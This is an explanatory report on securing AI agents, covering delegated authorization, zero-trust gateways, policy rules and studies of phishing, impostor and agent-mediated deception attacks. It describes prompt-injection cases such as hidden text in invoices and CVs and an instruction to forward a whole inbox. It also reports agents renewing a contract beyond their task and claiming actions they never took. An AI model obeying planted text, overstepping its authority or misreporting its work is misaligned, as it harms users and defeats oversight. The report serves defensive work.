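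By default, each employee approves each tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes the results as repeated consent prompts, no central control or audit trail, and personal accounts connected to work tools. An extension that the project declared stable in June 2026 moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees already use to sign in.

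The extension uses the grant that Parecki and colleagues designed. Once Tomas has signed in, the provider can issue a signed statement naming him, the agent's software and the outside system it wants to reach. The agent's software exchanges this statement for an access token from the outside system's own authorization server, which can still refuse or grant less access. Tomas sees no consent screen. Administrators can set the rules in one place, but if a group has too many permissions, every member's agent now gets them automatically.

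A company has to turn this extension on. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, extensions are "never active by default" and support for them varies between products. Okta, where Parecki works, was the first identity provider to support this one.

The stable extension also depends on a grant format that is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, circulates proposals as Internet-Drafts, which lapse after at most six months unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a uniform record of who is acting for whom. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed naming the agent when the user gives consent and making the agent prove its identity when it collects the token. The IETF lists that proposal as inactive. In April 2026, two months after the proposal had expired,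 WorkOS presented what appears to be the same idea as if it were a new draft, so a company shouldn't rely on a vendor for the status of a standard.

| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Trading one token for another | Approved, as a Proposed Standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | The rules that the Model Context Protocol builds on | Draft |
| Parecki and colleagues | Access to outside systems through the company's identity provider | Working-group draft, due to expire on 22 November 2026 |
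| Kasselman and colleagues | How agents should identify themselves and obtain access | Adopted by a working group, which replaced it with a draft of its own |
| McGuinness | A uniform record of who acts for whom | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 |
| Dissanayaka and Senarath | Naming the agent when the user consents | Expired on 26 February 2026 |

A company can build the exchange for Tomas's invoice now, since the standard for it is finished. If it also wants its agents to work with other companies' systems, it should expect to change parts of the design later.

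### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the assistant checks whether the staffing agency has charged this rate before by sending a question in ordinary text to an accounting agent run by Brennick's software supplier. If the accounting agent looks up the answer under its own service account, it becomes a confused deputy acting for another agent. The supplier's system has no record of Tomas, his rights, or the task's limit to one invoice.

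Forwarding Tomas's token would keep his name on the request, but it would also let the accounting agent, or anyone who broke into it, act with the assistant's access wherever the token is valid. Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern for a tool to forward a token it received. They describe a similar danger inside a single product made up of many small services, where an attacker could find an access token in a log file or crash report and reuse it with a larger payment amount. Their remedy is for the product to exchange the access token for a transaction token, which it passes between its own services. The transaction token carries the user's identity and the details of one transaction, such as the amount, and stops working if anyone changes them.

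When one agent passes a token to another, the receiving agent should exchange it for a new one of its own. The new token can grant less access, but it may lose the record of who asked. McGuinness explains why in *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*. Some access tokens put the user in the *sub* field, while others use it for a program working on its own or an agent working for somebody. The exchange standard has a separate field, *act*, for the acting party, but the grants that carry access between companies don't require it. Two systems can therefore both follow the standards and interpret the same token differently. The supplier's log might attribute the lookup to Tomas, the assistant or the accounting agent, depending on how each system read the fields. McGuinness is promoting his own proposal for a uniform record of who acts for whom, but he also helped write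 the grant he cites as an example of the gap.

In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a co-author of the Kasselman draft argues that the industry has no standards gap, only "an assembly gap", because the parts exist and people keep reinventing them. That is fair for Tomas's invoice inside Brennick but too generous for work that passes between companies, and the Kasselman draft leaves open how to derive permissions from a task. Newer individual drafts address the chain directly. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines identity across companies with evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to reduce an agent's authority.

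Even a perfect chain of names would not show what prompted a request. If the hidden line in invoice 2208 prompted the question to the accounting agent, the question would still come from a properly identified assistant acting for a real payroll clerk. Valenzuela lists "excessive implicit trust between agents" among the ways an attack spreads from one system to the next.

### A valid payment that nobody authorized

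Good tokens alone would not have stopped the invoice agent in OpenAI's example, which tried to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription so it could continue its work. Suppose the agent works for a finance clerk who may pay approved vendors. The agent may use the payment system up to a set amount, and the task token allows payments because paying invoices is the agent's job. The renewal payment falls within all three sets of permissions. The authorization server issues a credential, the payment goes through, and the clerk and the agent are correctly logged.

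The clerk lacks the right that matters here, which is to commit the company to a contract. Brennick would probably have that rule in a policy document, but the payment system receives only a vendor, an amount and an account, so it can't apply the rule. The overlap can be computed only from permissions that some system has recorded.

Brennick therefore has to write that limit into the task. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person. Brennick could let the agent pay only invoices that match an open purchase order. The agent's renewal would then fail, because nobody ordered it. The rule would need careful wording, though, because a renewal invoice might match last year's purchase order for the subscription if that order is still open.

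Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software should respond to a refusal by requesting the missing permission. If the authorization server checks only the clerk's permissions, which include making payments, it could grant the request at once, and the refusal would have achieved nothing. Brennick needs a server that recognizes when a request involves a new commitment and sends it to someone authorized to make that commitment.

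Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation inside the agent's own window is not enough. The authorization server has to issue the permission, and it can ask for approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on the approver's phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit well when approval is needed partway through a task, and that it may need more work.

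The approver also has to understand the request. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the system it affects and the destination, because the name of a familiar service reveals little about the action. A manager whose agent pays invoices all day may well approve a request that reads "Allow access to payments?", but would probably pause over "Renew the document-signing contract for twelve months".

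## Are people the weakest link?

Sending new contracts to a manager for approval is a safeguard only if the manager reads them. Security writers have long doubted that people carry out such checks carefully, and many call people the weakest link. If these writers are right, companies should welcome moving decisions from staff to agents.

### Where the phrase comes from

Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) observed that it had become common to call users the "weakest link in the security chain". Angela Sasse, a professor at University College London, had challenged the idea two years earlier in a study of passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*, a group at the British telecoms company BT asked her to find out "why these stupid users can't remember their passwords". The company's accountants had pushed for the study because resetting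 forgotten passwords cost money. Companies now give the task of resetting passwords to gatekeeper agents.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Many blamed the password rules. One employee said that having to choose a new password every month forced him to write it down. Others added a new number to the same word each time, but the versions were easy to mix up, so they wrote those down too.

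Security departments had also told staff very little, because they believed that secrecy about a defence makes it harder to attack. One employee thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. He didn't know that attackers use programs that try names and dictionary words automatically. Employees at the construction company, who could see the threats around them, took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse concluded that departments which treated users as inherently careless were causing much of the carelessness. Their study relied on a fairly small group's accounts of their own habits, so it is better evidence of how bad habits arise than of how common they are.

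Slate's *Calling Humans the Weakest Link in Computer Security Is Dangerous* (2016) argued that users' mistakes are evidence that technology is failing them. Winkler (2019), in *Security Experts, Not Users, Are the Weakest Link*, accepted that a single user can bring down a network but blamed the experts, who should expect users to make mistakes.

Winkler's argument shows a problem with the weakest-link metaphor. A chain breaks at its weakest link because nothing backs that link up, but a company can add other safeguards to protect against its people's mistakes. For example, Instagram users with two-factor authentication kept their accounts even when attackers could trigger a password reset. Training people to make fewer mistakes may achieve less. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive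 courses significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails, which are fake messages that try to make the reader open a harmful link or give up a password.

### What Verizon's 62% measures

People who blame staff often cite the yearly analysis of security breaches by the US telecoms company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, reported by almost a hundred contributors such as police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% the year before. It also reported that 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw and 13% with the abuse of a password or other credential. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that software flaws ranked first.

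The 62% is a share of all breaches, but the 31% is a share of known entry points in a set of 19,905 breaches that excludes those from employees' errors or misuse of their access. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), blurs this difference by giving the 31% as a share of all breaches.

The two categories can also overlap, because one describes how the attacker got in and the other describes whether people were involved. On the report's web page, Verizon includes social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker), phishing and stolen credentials in the human element. A breach could count towards both figures if the attacker entered through an unpatched server and then logged in to the payroll system with a stolen password.

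Neither figure measures blame. Suppose a clerk at Brennick types her password into a fake login page. The payroll system doesn't ask for a second factor, and her account can open every pay record although she needs only a few, so the thief copies them all. Verizon would count this as a breach with a human element, but it was the two gaps Brennick had left that let one mistake expose every record. Breaches that begin with a software flaw often involve human decisions too. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38%, and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organization also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

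People who repeat the figure still use it to assign blame. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) took that year's figure of 68% to mean that people are the greatest risk to an organization, a conclusion that suits SANS because it sells training. Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported the 62% under a heading about human error, but it also passed on Verizon's advice to design security around how people actually behave.

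Verizon's data can't show whether agents would do better than people. The data ends in November 2025, and the classification it uses defines a social attack as one that influences human behaviour, so it has no obvious category for attacks that deceive an agent.

### Two predictions about agents

Litvak sees the failure of training as a reason to automate the defence. An agent processes the last email of the day in the same way as the first, and it doesn't skim when a meeting is about to start. When developers find a mistake, they can correct it in every copy of the agent at once.

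In their January essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan compare a model with a drive-through worker and expect agents to do worse than people. They call current models "far more gullible than people" and say the models fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else is doing. They also think models lack the worker's "interruption reflex", or habit of stopping to check.

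They admit that people get fooled too. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. But their comparison relies on stories like this and one about a restaurant's ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. They give no failure rate for people or for models.

### Agents facing phishing emails

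Litvak measured how often models let phishing through. He tested 11 models, each with 10 sets of standing instructions, on 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, for a total of 220,000 judgements. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 11 models, wrote the phishing emails, each containing a real malicious link. The model under test had to decide whether to go ahead with the link or block it.

The standing instructions made an enormous difference. The table shows averages across all 11 models for three of them.

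| The agent's instructions | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on its instructions. Litvak warns that the efficiency instructions, which describe the agent as an executive assistant that avoids delays, are a natural choice for a company. Brennick might write something similar without thinking of it as a security decision.

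The models did much better when Litvak instructed them to compare the sender's web domain with the link's domain, since the two often differ in phishing emails. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in his collection, which made the rule look better than it would in an ordinary office, where a colleague may send a link to a shared document or a video call. On 100 additional legitimate emails whose sender and link domains differed, the same model blocked 72%.

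Attackers can also satisfy the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender and the link. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 30.1% on 73 phishing emails of this kind. Litvak examined the longer explanations that models gave for letting such emails through, and 98% were consistent with treating the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy. The models had followed instructions that were wrong about what an attacker can control. Litvak suggests giving agents tools that check outside facts, such as the age of a domain.

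Litvak did not test people himself. He quotes other researchers' phishing simulations, in which about 9% to 20% of people were fooled, but those people saw different emails while doing their normal work, whereas he asked the models outright to judge each email. He also chose links on trusted hosting sites because they are hard to recognize as malicious. He worked alone and left out the larger, slower models, so the experiment's most useful result is how much the instructions matter.

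### Agents facing impostors

A phishing email gives an attacker one chance to persuade the reader, while an impostor in a conversation can adjust the story along the way. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that manages a user's payments, shopping, travel and work. Another model, GPT-5.4, plays an impostor who messages the agent, builds trust, asks for something small, such as $50 for parking, and works up to a larger request, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack succeeds if the agent sends money without authorization or gives away sensitive credentials. The researchers wrote 160 cases in Chinese and 160 in English with advice from fraud specialists.

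Attacks succeeded some of the time against each of the 11 models. In Chinese, success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, but He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in English. A model's resistance in one language poorly predicted its resistance in the other.

| Model | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Claims the agent checked, Chinese | Actions it claimed but never took, Chinese |
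|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 15.1% | 216 |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 |

The fourth column best supports Schneier and Raghavan. The agents could often have called a relative or looked something up, but on average they checked only about 14.5% of the impostor's claims. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, 31.6%, yet 75.0% of the attacks against it still succeeded, so checking didn't guarantee a good decision.

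He and colleagues believe that the main defence is having a way to check, because attacks succeeded much more often in the harder cases, where the agent had no one to ask. That conclusion is shaky because in those cases the impostor also knew far more about the user, and losing the means to check would make little difference to agents that seldom checked anything. In the hardest cases, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the lie.

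Here too, caution made the model less useful. Only 0.6% of the Chinese attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with an added safety instruction, but the model refused 55% of legitimate requests in a separate test. Brennick's employees would soon find a way round an assistant that refused more than half of their requests.

He et al. report results only for models, so their experiment can't show whether a person would have resisted the same impostor. They cite $3.5 billion in reported US losses to impostors in 2025, which shows that people fall for such stories but not how often. A fair test would send the same messages to employees and agents with the same access and workload. Until someone runs that test, the claim that agents are "far more gullible than people" and the hope that they will be safer both remain plausible guesses. The experiments show that agents can fail often at a job companies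 are already giving them.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Even if agents and people failed equally often in a test, replacing people with agents would change the risk. Suppose an attacker sends the same phishing email to 1,000 Brennick employees, each of whom has a 2% chance of falling for it. If they decide independently, about 20 will be fooled. The chance that at least one is fooled, calculated with the formula for repeated attempts, is so close to 1 that Brennick should treat it as certain.

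Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one agent read the email instead, and that the agent falls for 2% of such emails. The copies share a model and instructions, so in the extreme case they all make the same decision, and one email in 50 fools every copy while the rest fool none.

| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled by one email | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that it fools nobody | About 1 in 600 million | 98% |
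| Chance that it fools all of them | Practically zero | 2% |

The copies do better than employees against an attacker who needs only one victim, such as a thief looking for any way into the network, but worse when the harm grows with the number of victims. An attacker can also keep rewriting the email, and 35 independent attempts at 2% each give about an even chance of finding one that works. That email would then work on every copy until Brennick changed the model, the instructions or the surrounding controls. Access makes the difference larger, because each fooled employee exposes one person's access, whereas every copy of Brennick's assistant uses the same service account.

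Real employees and real agents both fall somewhere between these extremes. A convincing fake message from the chief executive may fool a whole department, but one suspicious person can warn the others. Copies of an agent can give different answers because the harness picks their output partly at random and their inputs differ. Still, one bad assumption in the instructions misled models from several developers about Litvak's emails with matching domains. Buying agents from two suppliers would not make them fail independently if both were given the same instructions.

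### When the agent misleads its own user

In agent-mediated deception, an attacker corrupts an agent so that it misleads its own user. The user has given the agent a task and expects an answer, so he has less reason to be suspicious than someone who receives an email from a stranger. A company therefore may not be able to rely on users to notice the corruption.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 people recruited online. They built nine scenarios, each with an agent that an attack had already corrupted, and gave each participant three. In one, hidden text in a CV made a hiring agent favour that candidate. In another, a travel agent added $10 to the price of a competitor's ride because an attacker had altered the description of one of its tools. A third agent collected personal information from the user's emails, sent it to an attacker and deleted the evidence.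 Participants did their assigned work and then answered questions about it.

Li and colleagues counted participants as having "perceived" a risk if they answered yes or unsure when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Participants "identified" the attack if they could also describe correctly how it worked. Among people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived a risk and 2.7% identified the attack. Most people in this group had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

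People with advanced technical expertise noticed the problem slightly less often than everyone else, 6.8% of the time against 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust the process behind it. The gap appeared under all three kinds of warning they tried, but they report no significance test for it, and with 69 experts and 114 others, a difference of 2.8 points could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that expertise did not protect people. People with postgraduate degrees noticed the problem 4.64% of the time, against 10.68% for others, and this difference was statistically significant.

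Participants who trusted the agent less during a task noticed something odd more often (23.19% vs. 7.02%). Li and colleagues see this as evidence for a sceptical habit of mind. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the agent less because they had already noticed something odd.

The warnings made more difference than expertise did.

| Warning | What the participant saw | Noticed something unusual |
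|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a warning beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A box that stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For the travel agent, where participants would have had to look up prices, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

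These gains are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues describe no group that worked with an uncorrupted agent, so part of the gain may come from warnings making people more willing to answer "unsure" about anything. They also give conflicting sizes for the three groups, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The interrupting alert appeared when the output was suspicious, so something had already detected a problem, and a company with a detector that good could block the output instead.

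Warnings can also falsely reassure people. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One took the alert as a sign that somebody was looking after them, and said it had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### Asking a person to approve

Li and colleagues call the human user the last line of defence, but three quarters of their participants noticed nothing even with the interrupting alert. An approval prompt gives the person more power than a warning does, because the harness shows them a tool call and runs it only if they agree. Schneier and Raghavan recommend a version of this when they advise companies to train an agent for a narrow set of tasks and have it send everything else to a manager. The rules for when to send a request to a person should be written in ordinary code, because an agent that an impostor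 has persuaded has no reason to ask.

The main worry is habituation, the tendency to stop responding to a signal after seeing it many times without consequence. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on warning fatigue, and some of their participants described something similar. One checked the first few results and trusted the rest, and a teacher who used to double-check AI output decided that this agent was "just fine". But nobody spent more than about 40 minutes on the experiment, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how vigilance declines over weeks to future research. Their results are therefore indirect evidence of how a manager who approves requests all day would behave.

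There is still reason for concern. Suppose a manager at Brennick sees 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, so she sees a fraudulent one about every ten working days. Spending ten seconds on each request would take 33 minutes of her day, while approving everything unread would be right 99.95% of the time. She learns from experience that reading requests is a waste of time. Adams and Sasse found that staff likewise worked around monthly password changes, which demanded more effort than their jobs allowed.

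Brennick can ask the manager less often. If ordinary code approves the routine requests and only four a day reach her, she can spend several minutes on each.

The content of an approval prompt matters as much as its frequency. A summary by the agent is not enough, because a corrupted agent may leave out the important part, and even an honest-looking report can be false. In the impostor experiment, agents regularly claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police, so an approver who reads "identity confirmed by phone" might be relying on a call that never took place. Opus 4.6 made such false claims 195 times across the 160 Chinese cases. Adding a safety instruction to another model, GLM-5, cut successful attacks from 61.8% to 36.9% but raised false claims from 187 to 221.

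The harness should therefore build the prompt from its own records and the original documents. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the difference might look like this.

| What the agent might report | What the approver should see |
|---|---|
| "Update the haulage supplier's bank details" | The old and new account numbers side by side |
| "The supplier asked for the change" | The original message, with the sender's full address |
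| "I confirmed it with the supplier" | The harness's record of the call, or a note that it has none |
| "You can ring them on this number" | The telephone number Brennick had on file before the request |

The last row guards against accomplices. A phone number from the fraudulent message will reach someone who confirms the story, as the accomplices did in the hardest impostor cases. Putting the account numbers side by side makes checking quick, and the interrupting alert helped Li and colleagues' participants most when checking was quick.

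A prompt designed this way still relies on one person to catch what the agent and everyone before her missed. If she approves a fraudulent payment because the agent misdescribed it, the breach might well be counted in Verizon's 62%, although the company chose the agent, wrote the prompt and decided how many requests she would see. Some requests should never reach her. Nobody at Brennick has a good reason to email the whole pay table to an outside address, so a rule can block that automatically.

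## Enforcing access rules outside the model under zero trust

To block that email, Brennick needs software that checks each tool call before it runs and refuses any the rules don't allow. The model can't do this job, because planted text can change what it writes. Security engineers already have a design, called zero trust, that puts such checks between a requester and a system.

### Checking every request

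Under zero trust, a company checks every request on its merits, wherever it comes from. Older company networks mainly guarded the boundary, and attackers who got past it could move freely between systems (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST guide in which they describe this problem, tells planners to assume that an attacker is already inside the network.

At an airport, passengers go through one checkpoint, and after that everyone in the boarding area counts as screened. The checkpoint can't apply further rules there, so the area behind it should be as small as possible. Brennick's service account creates the equivalent of a very large boarding area, because the HR system accepts any request from the assistant once it has logged in.

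Zero trust moves access checks close to each resource and divides the work between two components. The policy decision point applies written rules to decide whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, carries out the decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection and issues any credential the connection needs.

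Suppose Brennick has installed these components, and Ines asks the assistant what she earned in September.

1. The model writes a call to the HR tool with the number 4471.
2. The harness attaches a delegated token that names Ines and the assistant, and sends the call to a gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway is the enforcement point, and it holds the call.
3. The gateway sends the policy engine the token, the action and the record number.
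4. The engine looks up who owns record 4471, finds that it is Ines, allows the call and logs the decision.
5. The policy administrator issues a short-lived credential for the HR system, and the gateway forwards the call with it.
6. The HR system checks the credential, applies its own rules and returns the record.

If the model had written 4472, the engine would have refused the call, and the HR system would never have received it. Planted text can't be used to message the engine directly either, because the design by Rose and colleagues keeps traffic between these components separate from ordinary program traffic.

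The engine can use more than the name on the token. Rose and colleagues list five kinds of information.

| Information | Example for Ines's call |
|---|---|
| The request | Read record 4471 through the staff assistant |
| The requester | Ines, a shift planner, who signed in an hour ago with a password and a code |
| The device | Her laptop and the server that runs the assistant, both with current security updates |
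| The resource's requirements | Pay records need a second factor and a device that Brennick manages |
| Outside warnings | No reports of an attack on the assistant's software |

The 2020 zero-trust guidance was written for people on laptops, so it assumed one device per request. An agent adds a second device, the server it runs on. Brennick has to check both, because a secure laptop doesn't help if someone has broken into the server.

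A policy engine can require every condition to hold, or it can combine the evidence into a score and allow requests above a threshold. A score is useful for deciding whether to ask Ines for another code, but it is a poor way to decide whose pay she may read, because strong evidence for one condition can make up for failing another. The Instagram attackers used a VPN to fake their location, which is one such piece of evidence.

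The engine can also evaluate each request alone or take recent history into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An engine that keeps history could raise an alert at 100. Brennick would have to count records separately for each employee, since the assistant may open thousands a day for the whole company.

For agents, zero trust has to be adjusted so that the gateway checks every call. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but their principles also let one decision cover a whole session. That suits a person who opens the payroll page to look at one thing. An agent, however, can make a harmless call, read a planted instruction, and make a harmful call a second later in the same session.

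### A rule for password resets

Engineers usually write such rules in a language made for the purpose. Help Net Security reports that the September 2026 guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson names two options, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Cedar is an open-source language developed by AWS. According to Xebia's *Cedar policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a Cedar rule specifies who is asking, which action they want and what it applies to, and it can add conditions on the values in the call or on facts about the user. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it.

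Brennick's rules for password resets might look like this:

```
// Own password
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"resetPassword",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.minutesSinceSecondFactor <= 10 &&
  context.sendLinkTo == resource.addressOnFile
};

// Help desk
permit (
  principal in Group::"HelpDesk",
  action == Action::"askApproverForReset",
  resource
)
when { context.sendLinkTo == resource.addressOnFile };

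// Administrators
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"resetPassword", Action::"askApproverForReset"],
  resource
)
when { resource.ownerIsAdministrator };
```

Here *principal* is the person the assistant is acting for, *resource* is the account whose password would change, and *context* holds facts about this request.

Ines first asks to reset her own password. She entered a code from her phone two minutes ago, and the call sends the reset link to her address on file. The own-password rule permits the reset, and the administrator rule doesn't apply to her, so the gateway forwards the call.

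Ines next asks the assistant to reset Tomas's password. The model finds the old help page that says a colleague may request this, and it writes the call. The own-password rule doesn't match because Tomas owns the account, and no other rule permits Ines to reset his password. The gateway therefore rejects the call, without anyone at Brennick having had to know about the help page or write a rule against it.

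Then Priya, who works on the help desk, asks for a reset for Tomas because he has lost his phone. The gateway denies the reset, then checks whether Priya may request approval for it. The help-desk rule allows this, so the request goes to Tomas's manager, who calls him on the number Brennick has on file. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so requesting approval has to be a separate action. Rittenhouse and Johnson want high-impact actions to go to a person regardless of the system's confidence.

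A manager's approval of a reset has to cover only that reset. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate in which each approval creates a single-use credential tied to the exact action, its targets and its values. The credential fails if anyone changes the request.

The rules are only as good as the information they compare, and planted text can influence some of it.

| Value in the rule | Source | Can planted text change it? |
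|---|---|---|
| The person asking | Delegated token | No |
| The account to reset | The model's call | Yes |
| Where the link goes | The model's call | Yes |
| Time since the second factor | Sign-in service | No |
| Address on file | HR directory | Only if the assistant has a tool that edits it |

The own-password rule is safe because it compares each value the model supplies with one that comes from outside the model. Brennick could make the rule even simpler by removing the destination from the reset tool, so the password system always uses the address on file.

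A broad permit rule can defeat refusal by default without anyone changing the setting. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reprints an AWS example in which an insurer lets every signed-in user run every tool, then forbids policyholders one report. The engine still refuses by default, but the broad rule permits everything else, including any tool the insurer adds later. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change data, and advises blocking new actions until someone reviews them. If Brennick names each permitted action, as in the rules above, new actions are blocked automatically.

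### Four places for the same rule

Brennick's rule is that a reset link goes only to the address on file. The company could put this rule in the assistant's instructions, the agent's software, the gateway or the password system.

| Place | Information available | What gets past it | Rules that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation | Persuasive or planted text | Guidance, such as asking when a request is unclear |
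| Agent's software | The task and every earlier call | Calls that a developer forgot to check | Limits tied to a task, such as only invoice 2208 |
| Gateway | The user's token and each call sent through it | Calls that reach a system by another route | Rules that many agents share, such as who may use which tool |
| Target system | Its own records | Calls that are wrong only for the current task | Limits on the effect, such as where a reset link may go |

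Rittenhouse and Johnson reject the prompt as a control and call refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents. This refusal works even while the model is misbehaving. A check in the agent's software can also work, but every team has to remember to write one, and the kits Mellafe Zuvic examined did not include it. AWS cites this problem as the reason to move the decision out of both the model and the application, to a single checkpoint that auditors can verify separately.

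AWS sells such a gateway and acknowledges that it covers only the traffic that companies route through it. If Brennick's assistant could also run scripts and open network connections, a script could contact the HR system directly. Rose and colleagues therefore require that resources be reachable only through an enforcement point. The HR system should refuse connections from anywhere but the gateway, and Brennick has to cancel the old service account's key. Otherwise, requests could still bypass the gateway.

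OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Payment systems should enforce payment thresholds, and code repositories should block unsafe changes. In its example, a programming agent reads a planted instruction to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may follow the instruction and waste some time, but the repository blocks the change.

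For a password reset, the closest place to enforce access rules is the password system, and Meta promised an equivalent check for Instagram. But the password system has no record of the assistant's current task, so a limit such as "only invoice 2208" belongs in the gateway or the agent's software. OpenAI concedes that no single layer can determine that an action is safe.

Brennick may want the address check in both the gateway and the password system, but the two copies can become inconsistent. Jing found that two parts of his own system filled in one field differently, so the same request got opposite decisions depending on its route. Tests should send the same request by every route and compare the decisions.

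### Progent: a gate with rules for each task

Brennick's password rules stay the same from one request to the next. Fixed rules work less well for email, because the overlap rule allows email only when the task requires it.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; since revised), a model writes a separate set of rules for each task. Ordinary code then checks the tool name and argument values of every tool call against the rules and refuses any call they don't allow. The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text.

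In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If that instruction fools the model, the model will propose allowing the forwarding too.

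Progent guards against this by comparing the old rules with the proposed ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A(P′)* the set that the new rules would allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A rule change needs approval unless every call the new rules allow was already allowed. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two sets of rules, so planted text cannot persuade it. Replacing one permitted recipient with another needs approval because it allows a message that the old rules would have blocked.

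Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No gate | 39.9% |
| First rules kept for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

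Their main result, the 1.0%, comes from a setup that approved every expansion automatically, which they chose to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison could not have stopped anything in that test, so the protection came from a model writing sensible rules and code applying them. The 0% result depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness who never approves a malicious recipient. The experiments on warnings and approval prompts suggest that real reviewers would be less reliable. Still, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to check.

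On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped those too. Newer agents were less vulnerable to begin with. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 6.8% without a gate and 0.5% with one.

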